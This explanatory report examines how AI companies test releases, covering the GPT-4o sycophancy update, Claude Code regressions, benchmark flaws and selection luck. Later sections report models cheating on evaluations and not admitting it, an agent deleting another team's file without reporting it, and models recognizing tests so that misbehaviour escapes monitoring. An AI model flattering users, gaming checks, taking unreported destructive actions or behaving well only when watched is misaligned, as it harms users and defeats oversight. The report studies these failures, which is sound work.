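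But rerunning also lets real faults through if they appear only some of the time. Suppose a fault makes a test fail 80% of the time. A team that allows five runs and accepts a single pass will miss the fault 67% of the time. A developer interviewed for *Cross-Project Flakiness* (2026), a study of the OpenStack cloud software, described colleagues who reran checks "until they got lucky", after which the fault became a problem for everyone. AI models vary from run to run by design, so their testers are constantly tempted to do the same.

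### When the number of changes grows

In an invented example, a company makes 100 changes a week, 2% of them are harmful, and its tests catch 90% of the harmful ones. On average, the company makes two harmful changes a week, and its tests miss one every five weeks.

If AI raises the number of changes to 800 a week while the tests and the share of harmful changes stay the same, 16 harmful changes arrive each week and 1.6 get past the tests. Users then meet eight times as many faults as before. To get back to 0.2 a week, the tests would have to miss only 1.25% of harmful changes instead of 10%, or only 0.25% of changes could be harmful instead of 2%. The factor of eight matches the growth in lines of code per engineer at Anthropic, but that figure measures lines rather than changes, and nobody has published the other figures for a leading AI company.

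More faults don't necessarily make a product worse, because the additional changes also bring improvements and AI can speed up repairs. If eight times as many faults get through testing but each lasts an eighth as long, users will face the same number at any moment. This is a good defense when the fault makes a chatbot a little worse at arithmetic, but not when it causes harm that a repair can't undo, because then the number of faults that get through matters more than how long each one lasts.

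### What cheaper testing solves

AI also makes tests easier to write and run. Anthropic says that teams without automated evaluations can't tell real regressions from noise or try a change on hundreds of scenarios before shipping it. If tests miss faults only because they have too few tasks, testing can keep up with faster development. Raising the catch rate from 90% to 98.75% takes about 76% more tasks per change, if all harmful changes cause equal losses and the false-alarm rate stays at 5%. A company that also made eight times as many changes would run about 14 times as many tasks a week, which it could plausibly manage with thousands of agents.

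It could also lower the threshold for raising an alarm, which requires no extra tasks. But to reach 98.75% that way, it would have to accept a false-alarm rate of about 25% on each measure. Even with a single measure, false alarms would rise from about five a week to about 190, and someone would have to investigate them.

Companies can also make each test more efficient. Kübler and colleagues ran a model ten times on 12,032 questions with some added randomness, and the outcome never changed on 5,604 of them. Dropping those questions nearly halved the test but kept most of the questions on which compressed versions of the model differed from the original. In customer service, *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes simulated customers that hold 100 conversations with a new agent in under ten minutes, and that exposed several faults before real customers encountered them. By the rule of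 three, however, 100 conversations without a failure exclude only failure rates above about 3%.

More runs do not help if the test differs from real use. The simulated customer-service agent received made-up responses from any tool that could change something, so its real side effects went untested. Williams and colleagues had a similar problem predicting how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave. They had it continue conversations that users had held with an earlier model. For misbehavior whose rate changed by at least half, this method predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, against 54% for OpenAI's existing tests on the same categories. But it greatly underestimated how often GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The actual rate was 35.2 times per 100,000 replies, 21 times the predicted 1.7. The team traces most of this error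 to differences between the simulation and the real product, which a larger sample would not have removed.

Companies often cut grading costs by having an AI model judge the answers, but this introduces errors because the verdict can depend on the model and the wording of its instructions. Adding more answers doesn't average out these errors. Messing (2026) found in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that standard errors calculated in the usual way were 53% to 70% too small in two applications. The problem gets worse as the data grow, because the calculated interval narrows around a result that may be biased. A company that runs 14 times as many tasks with the same judge could become very confident of a wrong answer. Varying the judges and their instructions would help. AI-written tasks can have the same weakness as DROP's questions,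 because a thousand variations on 50 ideas contain much less information than a thousand independent tasks.

A larger test also doesn't find faults in behavior it doesn't cover. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a 3% drop that appeared only when engineers ran a broader set of evaluations. Suppose 5% of harmful changes affect something that no test checks. At 800 changes a week, tests that caught every other fault would still miss 0.8 harmful changes a week, four times the old level.

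Tests on real users are harder to scale up, because AI does not give a company more users or more time. If 800 changes each need a separate group for an A/B test, each group can be only an eighth as large as with 100 changes, and the smallest loss it can detect is nearly three times as big. Companies can run overlapping trials on the same people, but then they must work out which change caused which effect. They can also test changes in batches, at the risk that one change's improvement will hide another's harm.

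## Releases that passed their tests and were worse

Running more tests, or larger ones, doesn't catch faults that none of the tests cover. In 2025 and 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released several changes that passed their checks but made their products worse. Both companies published postmortems explaining what went wrong and why nobody caught it sooner. The faults all concern product quality, but the update that made ChatGPT flatter users was also a safety problem, because many people ask the chatbot for personal advice.

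### How flattery got through OpenAI's checks

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 combined the new reward for thumbs-up votes with changes involving fresher data and ChatGPT's memory of users' earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Besides complimenting users, the new version validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

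Votes can encourage sycophancy because people rate the answers to their own questions. Someone who asks whether a business plan is good may well prefer to hear that it is. *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) quotes the AI researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the reply. Lambert adds that training a model on several rewards will favor whichever is easiest to increase.

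The way OpenAI picked the winning version may have made the problem worse. Drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that engineers built many candidates, kept the handful with the highest scores for intelligence and safety, and A/B tested those on some users. Users preferred one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to return to it each day. But flattery can make people like a chatbot and come back to it, so a company that selects for user preference and daily return may be choosing the most flattering candidate.

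OpenAI's offline tests of behavior generally looked good. Lambert estimates that the company could check hundreds of signals before a release, but none of its launch tests measured sycophancy. It had reason to add such a test, because its Model Spec discouraged sycophancy, some of its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, and Anthropic had built a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

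Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, agrees in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now* that the company should have had a test for sycophancy, but he questions what it would have shown. The previous version of GPT-4o was already sycophantic, so a regression test comparing it with the new version might have found only a modest increase, and someone would still have had to decide how much was too much.

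OpenAI says that before the launch, some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but that testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy in hands-on testing, since some were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries go further, citing three employees who said the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. In both accounts, OpenAI knew that experienced people were uneasy and launched anyway because the users in the trial liked the model.

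The programmer Simon Willison (2025) called this the biggest mistake of the episode. Lambert is more sympathetic, because researchers work by improving what they can measure, and an unexplained feeling is hard to weigh against hundreds of good scores. OpenAI has not said how often its testers feel uneasy about a model that turns out to be fine, so outsiders cannot tell how many good releases a stricter rule would have delayed.

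Users complained as soon as the ChatGPT update reached everyone. When one user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI had not announced the update because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. Afterward, it added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to explain even small updates and their known limitations.

### Three faults in Claude Code

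Users of Claude Code complained through much of March and April 2026 that it had become worse. The models had not changed, and Anthropic eventually traced the complaints to three changes in the software and settings around them.

Anthropic made the first change on March 4, when it lowered Claude Code's default effort setting from high to medium. The setting controls how long the model reasons before it acts, and on high the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. Anthropic's tests had shown slightly less intelligent results and much shorter waits on most tasks with the medium setting, and the company judged the loss worth accepting. Users soon reported that the tool felt less intelligent. Anthropic first tried to make the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on the default. It reversed the change on April 7 and called it the wrong tradeoff.

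On March 26 Anthropic made a second change, intended only to save time and money. Claude Code sends the conversation so far with every request, including the model's earlier reasoning, and Anthropic keeps a cached copy to avoid processing everything again. The copy expires when a session is idle, so a user's first request after an hour away is slow and expensive. Anthropic decided to shrink that request by deleting old reasoning once, when the user returned.

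A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn. Once a session had been idle for an hour, the model kept only its most recent block of reasoning, so it continued editing code with no record of why it had made its earlier edits. Users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. Each deletion also made the cached copy useless, which Anthropic thinks is why some people hit their usage limits early.

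The bug got past several human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests, automated verification and Anthropic's own use of the product. It appeared only in sessions resumed after more than an hour idle, and a typical automated test starts a new session and finishes within minutes. An engineer who had thought of this case could have tested it easily by moving the clock forward an hour, sending three messages, and checking that the reasoning from the first was still there at the third.

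Anthropic called this a "corner case", but some customers work that way most of the time. Willison (2026) had 11 such sessions open when the postmortem came out, and estimated that he spent more time prompting in old sessions than in new ones. Engineers often call a situation rare because it is rare in their tests, when they may not know how common it is among users.

The third change was a line in Claude Code's system prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 tends to write at length, so Anthropic added an instruction to keep text between actions to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Weeks of internal testing showed no regressions, and Anthropic released the line with the new model on April 16. While investigating the complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. A small test could easily miss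 a drop of that size, even if it covered the right skill. Anthropic removed the line on April 20.

Anthropic reports a drop on one evaluation from a broader set, but doesn't say how many evaluations it ran or how much the scores normally vary, so the drop could be a false alarm. That is less likely because two models showed the same drop. Removing the line was sensible in any case, because doing so had almost no downside.

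Anthropic says it began investigating reports in early March but at first found them hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. Neither its evaluations nor its employees' use reproduced the problems. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company at first implied nothing was wrong, and that some customers felt "gaslit" and canceled their subscriptions. Anthropic disputes that it lacked transparency.

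The size of the product's decline is hard to establish. The head of the security firm TrustedSec told Forbes that the firm had measured a 47% drop in Claude's code quality. Nolan doesn't explain how TrustedSec measured this, and the 3% figure covers only the prompt line. Nolan also cites tests by another security company, Veracode, in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, but the older Opus 4.1 had done so in 51%. That comparison provides very little evidence about a decline in March.

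### An audit from a user's own records

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports that one customer, Stella Laurenzo, published an independent audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files, containing 234,760 tool calls (actions such as opening a file or running a command). She found that Claude had become more likely to edit code without studying it first.

The GitHub user benvanik (2026) posted the audit as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* and noted that Claude had produced it from the user's data. Claude read 6.6 files per edit between January 30 and February 12, and 2.0 between March 8 and March 23. The share of edits to files that it had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%, and the user interrupted it more than six times as often per tool call.

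InfoQ considers these symptoms a close match for the three causes Anthropic identified, but most of the decline happened before any of those faults existed. Claude was already reading only about three files per edit in the last two full weeks of February, and Anthropic's first listed change came on March 4. Anthropic had also introduced a new model, Opus 4.6, in February, and in early March the user went from running a few agents at a time to many, across ten projects. Either change could have affected the figures without any fault in the product.

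The audit attributed the decline to a reduction in the model's reasoning, and linked the decline to an update that hid the reasoning from users. Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied under the name bcherny that the update changed only the display, not how much the model reasoned. The audit is therefore good evidence that Claude's behavior changed a great deal in one person's work, but weaker evidence about the cause.

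The audit's method could still be useful to a company because it measured how the agent worked, while most evaluations check whether the agent finished the task. A model that stops reading files before editing them may still complete many short test tasks and then fail in a large codebase. The audit suggested monitoring such signs across all users as an early warning, and a company could count file reads and edits without reading anyone's code.

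### When the model is sound and the servers are not

Anthropic had a similar problem earlier, in August and early September 2025, when three bugs in the systems that run its models made some of Claude's answers worse. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) describes how each bug arose.

On August 5, some requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 began going to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer conversations. The error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On August 29, a routine change to how the company spread work among its servers made the error far more common, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of requests. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

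Some users can notice a fault like this more easily than a test can detect it. Even if every misrouted request had failed, a fault in 0.8% of requests could have lowered an average score by at most 0.8 points. But the routing was "sticky", so when one message went to the wrong server, the same person's later messages usually went there too. A few people got one poor answer after another, while most saw nothing unusual. An evaluation that reached the model by another route would have missed the fault.

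On August 25, a faulty setting on some of the Google chips that run Claude began to corrupt its output, so Thai or Chinese characters occasionally appeared in English answers. Around the same time, engineers rewrote the code that chooses the next token, or fragment of text. To save time, this code used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens, but under certain conditions the method dropped the most probable one. The engineers removed a December 2024 workaround that had been hiding this defect, because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause.

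This last bug was very hard to reproduce. It came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were switched on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic's evaluations missed the problems, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company's privacy rules also slowed the search, because they limit engineers' access to conversations that users haven't reported (Anthropic, quoted in Willison, 2025). Detailed user reports helped the company find the bugs, according to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public log of the incident.

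Anthropic responded with more sensitive evaluations, some of which now run continuously on the systems that serve customers. It also began testing for unexpected characters before each deployment, and replaced the approximate method with a slightly slower exact one. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Mike Hearn, who found an apparent lack of unit tests the most interesting thing about the postmortem and thought the company was relying too heavily on evaluations. Hearn has a point about the token bug, because "return the most probable tokens" is an exact requirement, unlike a good answer from Claude, which nobody can fully specify. A unit test can compare the result with the right one for many sizes of input.

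### Why the checks missed them

OpenAI found nothing wrong with its changes when it considered them one by one, and Anthropic says its prompt line did harm "in combination with other prompt changes". The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of changes. Ten changes form 45 pairs, while 80 form 3,160. Most pairs don't interact, and a company can test the finished version instead of every pair. But OpenAI's launch tests of the finished version missed the decline in quality because none of them measured the quality that had declined.

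Other faults depended on a state that the tests never entered, such as a session resumed after an hour. These gaps in testing are harder to prevent than the missing sycophancy test. OpenAI could have found that gap by checking its Model Spec for principles it had no test for, but no similar list exists of all the states a product can be in. Lambert makes this point about ChatGPT's memory, which gives each user a slightly different product. To test it, OpenAI would have to invent users who together represent everyone, which Lambert considers almost impossible to do completely.

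Many of Anthropic's employees, who use Claude Code all day and might have run into the caching bug by chance, were using a separate build that the company keeps for trying out new features. An internal experiment with message queues made the bug harder to reproduce, and an unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning suppressed it in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public build. Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use the exact public build, but those who switch will no longer find faults in the next version.

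Staff can also miss a fault because they use the product differently from most users. Lambert says that many people at leading AI companies work with carefully written prompts or special versions of the models, and so lose sight of what an average user gets. This may help explain why OpenAI underestimated how many people wanted personal advice, a use the company later said had not been a primary focus. It would not explain the complaints about Claude Code, many of which came from expert programmers.

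After each incident, the companies added the tests they had lacked. Those tests should catch the same fault if it returns, but they may miss the next one. In September 2025 Anthropic promised to monitor the quality of its production systems continuously. Six months later, the faults were in Claude Code's own settings and software, while the systems it had promised to monitor were working properly. Its April 2026 remedies follow the same pattern, with a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever the system prompt changes and a review tool that can see more of the surrounding code.

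### What the cases say about automation

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic blames AI-written code in its account of the GPT-4o update or the Claude Code faults, respectively. OpenAI blames missing tests, its own decision to launch and the way it combined training signals. In Claude Code, one fault came from a default setting that Anthropic chose deliberately, and another came from a sentence of English. Only the caching fault was a programming error. Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code by then and may have written the code at fault, but Anthropic doesn't say.

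The cases therefore cannot show that AI writes worse code than people do, or that faster development caused these faults. An outsider also can't use them to calculate how often releases go wrong, because companies rarely write postmortems about uneventful ones. AI might even make bad releases less common, since a newer Claude model found the caching bug when Anthropic later asked it to review the change.

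These releases show that a well-funded company can run every standard kind of check and still release a worse product. The claim that testing keeps releases under control, whoever wrote the code, depends on those checks, so gaps in them matter more as AI increases the number of changes.

### Catching a fault early and reversing it

When tests miss a fault, software companies have long relied on noticing it early and undoing it before it does much damage. OpenAI says in its postmortem that its evaluations won't catch everything, that use by real people helps it spot subtle problems, and that it will fix them quickly. Staged rollout and rollback form a second defense behind the tests. How well this defense works depends largely on how long a fault lasts, and the postmortems give the relevant dates.

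| Fault | Reached users | Repair | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flattery | April 25, 2025 (full rollout) | April 28 (rollback began) | 3 |
| Claude requests sent to the wrong servers | August 5, 2025 | September 4 (first fix) | 30 |
| Stray characters in Claude's answers | August 25, 2025 | September 2 | 8 |
| Dropped tokens in Claude Haiku 3.5 | August 25, 2025 | September 4 | 10 |
| Claude Code's lower reasoning default | March 4, 2026 | April 7 | 34 |
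| Claude Code's caching bug | March 26, 2026 | April 10 | 15 |
| Claude Code's length limits | April 16, 2026 | April 20 | 4 |

Undoing a change rarely caused the delay. OpenAI's rollback took about a day, and Anthropic removed the length limits as soon as a test linked them to the problem. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause of the caching bug. The fault that lasted longest, a single default setting, was the simplest to reverse. Anthropic had announced the new default and users complained almost immediately, but it stayed in place for 34 days because the company hoped that people would change the setting themselves.

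A staged rollout can greatly reduce the harm. If a product has 100 million daily users and the company gives a faulty version to 1% of them for three days before withdrawing it, the exposure is 3 million user-days (1 million users × 3 days). If everyone gets it at once and the repair takes 15 days, as with the caching bug, the exposure is 1.5 billion user-days (100 million users × 15 days), or 500 times as much. The smaller group accounts for a factor of 100 and the shorter time for a factor of 5.

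The small group also makes the fault easier to recognize. Anthropic struggled to distinguish complaints about a real fault from the usual ones because, when a fault reaches everyone, there is no unaffected group to compare with. If 1% of users have the new version and complain twice as often as the rest, the company knows that something is wrong and which version is responsible. With a million people in the group, even a modest rise in complaints would stand out.

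Anthropic has promised gradual rollouts for any change that might reduce the model's intelligence, with "soak periods" in which the change runs for a while before wider release. But someone has to recognize in advance that a change carries this risk. The caching change was supposed to save time and money without affecting quality, so an engineer might reasonably have exempted it.

More frequent changes also make staged rollout harder. If a company makes 100 changes a week and tries each for three days, about 43 are on trial at any moment, and giving each its own 1% of users would use 43% of all users. At 800 changes a week, about 343 would be on trial at once, but there are only 100 separate 1% groups, so the company would have to batch or overlap the trials.

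### Faults that users like, and faults nobody can undo

A staged rollout would probably not have stopped the GPT-4o update, because a trial of a few days cannot measure how months of flattery affect someone. OpenAI did try the new version on a small group first, and that group liked it. If the company had expanded the release from 1% of users to 10% and then to half, its measures might have looked good at every step, and the larger numbers would only have made it more confident. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the update's problems, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

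Complaints after the full release did reveal the problem, but users don't always object to this kind of fault, and they may complain when a company fixes it. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which flattered people less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told employees in October that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that included a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

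Rollback also requires a good earlier version. OpenAI returned its users to the version from late March, known internally as GG. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than the versions before it. The rollback removed the worst of the flattery but left a milder form in place for hundreds of millions of people. A company that goes back far enough to remove a fault also loses the improvements it has added since the fault appeared, and that loss grows with each new improvement.

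Some of the harm from a faulty release remains after the release is fixed. Programmers who used Claude Code in March may still have the code it wrote for them, which the April 10 fix did not repair. A Reddit user quoted by InfoQ pointed out that someone working with the agent can notice and correct a drop in quality, but in an automated pipeline it stays hidden "until 3 tasks downstream". With ChatGPT the damage could be far more serious. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with the chatbot, including nine who were hospitalized and three who died. Although they do not attribute these cases to the April update, which lasted only a few days, no rollback could have undone them.

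A small trial gives limited reassurance about rare and dangerous behavior, even if it finds no failures. If a version runs for 3 million user-days without a dangerous failure, the rule of three excludes rates above about one in a million user-days. At 100 million users a day, that still allows up to about 100 failures daily. The calculation also assumes that the company would notice every failure, which is doubtful when the failure is, for instance, useful advice to someone planning an attack.

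When a company publishes a model's weights, it loses most of this second defense. It can release a corrected version, but it cannot delete the copies people have already downloaded or make anyone switch. It also cannot give the weights to 1% of the public and wait, because the first people to download them can pass them on. It can offer the model on its own servers for a few months first and publish the weights only if nothing goes wrong, but it cannot withdraw them if it finds a fault later.

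## Whether a passing score still shows that a model is sound

A company that can't withdraw a release depends entirely on the tests it ran beforehand. But an unsound model can score well even on a large test of the right behavior. The test may be faulty or too easy, or the company may have tested many candidates and picked one that scored well by luck. The model may also have cheated, or behaved well only because it recognized that it was being tested.

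### Tests that wear out

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard measure of models' coding ability. Each of its 500 tasks gives a model a bug report from an open-source project and the code from before the fix. The model's change counts as a solution if it passes hidden tests of the fix and breaks none of the project's regression tests. OpenAI built the set from a larger benchmark in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on the set in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that many of the tests were wrong and that models had seen some of the answers.

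The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the cause was the models or the tasks. It took 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six experienced engineers review each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them. The most common fault was that the tests checked for details missing from the task description. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the bug report, so a correct fix that used another name would fail. When OpenAI built the set, it had three experts check every task to try to remove such faults.

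About 82 tasks, or 16% of the set, are faulty. If no model could pass them fairly, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%, and the leading models were already close to that.

The other problem was contamination, meaning that a model has seen the test's questions or answers during training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and for some tasks each could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Because contamination raises scores while faulty tests lower them, no simple adjustment can correct the results. In a regression test, a new version that has seen more of the answers could beat an old version that programs better.

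OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited it too. The top score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. If that estimate is right, the top-scoring model, which fails only 19.7% of the tasks, must pass at least a third of the broken ones. Some of the broken tasks have tests too weak to detect an incomplete fix. Human reviewers thought this was the main fault in 9.4% of all the tasks, and AI reviewers in 4.1%. For a release gate, a weak test is worse than an overly strict one, because it lets bad code through.

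OpenAI proposes using AI to check the tests. Its agents can now inspect tasks, run the code and study failed attempts at a depth that was too expensive until recently. The company also wants experienced programmers to write new tasks from scratch, because bug reports and fixes written for colleagues often don't match each other well enough to make a fair test.

Saturation also affects the tests companies use to judge whether a model can do AI research. In CORE-Bench, a model has to rerun the code behind a published paper and confirm the results. Anthropic reports that models scored about 20% in 2024 and saturated the test fifteen months later. METR measures how long a person would need for the tasks a model can complete. It put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, "at the upper end" of what it could measure without new tasks. A model that has reached a test's ceiling can become much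 more capable without scoring higher, so the test can't show whether the model has crossed a higher capability threshold.

Tests for harmful answers have also become less informative. In a document on its August 2026 updates to GPT-5.6, OpenAI wrote that its standard safety tests had become "relatively saturated". It now uses harder ones, built from real conversations in which existing models did not yet respond ideally. These leave room for improvement, but they may overstate how much a new model has improved. Models answer partly at random, so some of the original failures happened by chance, and a new model that is no safer overall will probably avoid some of them.

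### Picking the best of fifty

Luck has a similar effect when a company makes many versions of a model and keeps the one with the best score. AI agents make this much easier because they can produce and test versions day and night.

Suppose agents produce 50 candidates that are all equally good. The company tests each with a standard error of 1 point, and the errors are independent. About one score in 44 will be more than 2 points too high, so among 50 candidates there is a 68% chance of at least one such score. The average lead of the winner over the candidates' true level is

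$$\text{lead} = \sigma \, k \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{k-1}\,dx$$

where *k* is the number of candidates, *σ* is the standard error, and *φ* and *Φ* are the density and cumulative probability of the normal distribution. With 50 candidates the lead is about 2.25 points, and all of it is luck.

| Candidates | Winner's average lead from luck, in points |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
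| 50 | 2.25 |
| 400 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |

Making eight times as many candidates adds less than a point to the lead. But even a small lead is enough for a worse model to pass a regression test and be released. Suppose all 50 candidates are really 1 point worse than the current version, whose true score the company knows accurately. The winner will still look about 1.25 points better than the current version on average, and at least one candidate is almost certain to beat the current version's score.

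The winner's luck on the first test doesn't carry over to a held-out test made of tasks that played no part in the choice. On that test, the winner will score 1 point below the current version on average. If the new test's standard error is also 1 point, the worse model will still score higher about 16% of the time. A larger test would reduce that chance.

Reusing the held-out test makes a passing score misleading again. Suppose the winner fails it, and the agents make 50 more candidates and try the new winner on the same tasks. If every winner is really 1 point worse than the current version, each has a 16% chance of passing by luck, and the chance that at least one passes in ten rounds is about 82%. The team would then have used the held-out test to choose a model, just as it used the first test. It can avoid this by replacing the tasks or by requiring a larger lead after each attempt.

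Choosing the top scorer is still sensible when candidates differ in quality. If their true quality has a standard deviation of 1 point, the same as the test's error, the top scorer of 50 will score about 3.2 points above average but be only about 1.6 points better. The company gets a better model than it would by choosing at random, but only half the improvement it measured.

Choosing a model by its test results weakens evidence about danger even more. A model that fails 3 times in 1,000 has about a 5% chance of passing 1,000 tests in a row. But if a company tests 50 such models, the chance that at least one passes them all is about 92%. If the company releases that one and reports only its result, the rule of three no longer holds.

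In an Anthropic project from April 2026, a high score did not fully carry over to larger models. AI agents studied whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, and the score was the share of a performance gap that a method closed. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours of designing experiments and building on the results. The agents' result "didn't transfer cleanly" to models of the size Anthropic sells. Repeated selection on the same measure may explain part of this, though the larger models may also have posed a different problem.

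### Models that cheat on the test

Selection can mislead a company even when every model takes the test honestly. Cheating adds another source of false passes. If a model can really solve a share *p* of the tasks, and gets away with cheating on a share *c* of the rest, then

$$\text{measured score} = p + (1-p)\,c$$

Suppose an update lowers a coding assistant's real success rate from 70% to 67%. If the old version never cheated and the new one cheats successfully on 9% of the tasks it can't solve, both will score about 70%. Adding more tasks to the regression test won't reveal the loss.

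Cheating in tests for dangerous abilities can make a model look more dangerous than it is, because the model may appear to have solved a hacking task that it bypassed. This error is on the cautious side, but an evaluator who corrects for it may still have no usable result. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in this way.

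AISI reviewed its own tests of hacking ability, in which models may attack a simulated system but must follow rules about which parts they may touch. Every model it examined sometimes tried to break the rules without being prompted. When asked afterward, models didn't consistently admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. More capable models did not cheat more often, which AISI takes as a sign that how a company trains a model matters more than the model's ability.

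For its published results, AISI has people read the transcripts, and it believes no successful cheating remains in its scores. An AI monitor helps them search but can miss cases. The US standards agency NIST also had people confirm the successful cheating that its AI reviewer detected in older test data, and it too warned that the reviewer could miss cases. Reading transcripts takes time, and AISI worries that faster release cycles will leave outside evaluators too little of it.

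The widest comparison of cheating rates comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan began publishing on December 1, 2026. Its test gives agents ordinary jobs in which they could take a forbidden shortcut. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times. A model's cheating rate is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

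| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | Several | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

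The small differences in this table mean little. With only 25 scenarios, the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, and repeating a scenario five times doesn't add new scenarios. But the difference between 1% and 50% is far too large for that kind of chance to explain. Gray Swan keeps its tasks private so that they stay out of training data. It pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

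Vaid (2026) found in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* that agents copy cheats from each other, so these rates may not hold when agents work in teams. The rates also come from one set of scenarios, so a rate of 0.8% doesn't mean that a model cheats in 0.8% of its work for customers.

The low rates at the top suggest that training can greatly reduce cheating, which AISI considers a more fundamental remedy than catching it. But after evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) wrote that it could become more worried about catastrophic misalignment if future models showed much less bad behavior, because the models might have learned to avoid detection. On this view, the score alone can't distinguish a well-behaved model from one that hides its misbehavior. METR thinks developers need to check which of the two their training produces, and that this is "impossible to validate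 in a traditional pre-deployment evaluation paradigm" because it requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

### Models that recognize a test

METR's worry depends partly on evaluation awareness, which can mislead testers even when a model never breaks a rule of the test.

Suppose a model misbehaves once in 1,000 real conversations, but never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 95% of tests, it will misbehave in only 1 test conversation in 20,000, so the company will need 20 times as many test conversations to see the same number of failures. If it recognizes every test, the company will see no failures however many tests it runs.

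Researchers can measure this awareness by showing a model a conversation and asking whether it came from a test or from real use. They can also search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, or for any reasoning about how people will grade or oversee the model, which OpenAI calls metagaming. OpenAI notes that metagaming does no harm in itself, but that a model would need it to get around monitoring.

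A model can also recognize a test without writing anything about it. According to Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, Anthropic looked for signs of this in Claude Mythos Preview's internal activity and studied the effect of suppressing them. If a model behaves worse once researchers suppress these signs, its good score depended partly on recognizing the test.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 labeled almost 100% of conversations from traditional evaluations such as SWE-bench as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. These rates show how well the model can recognize a test when asked, but it might not consider the question otherwise. Coding benchmarks may also be easier to recognize than well-made safety tests.

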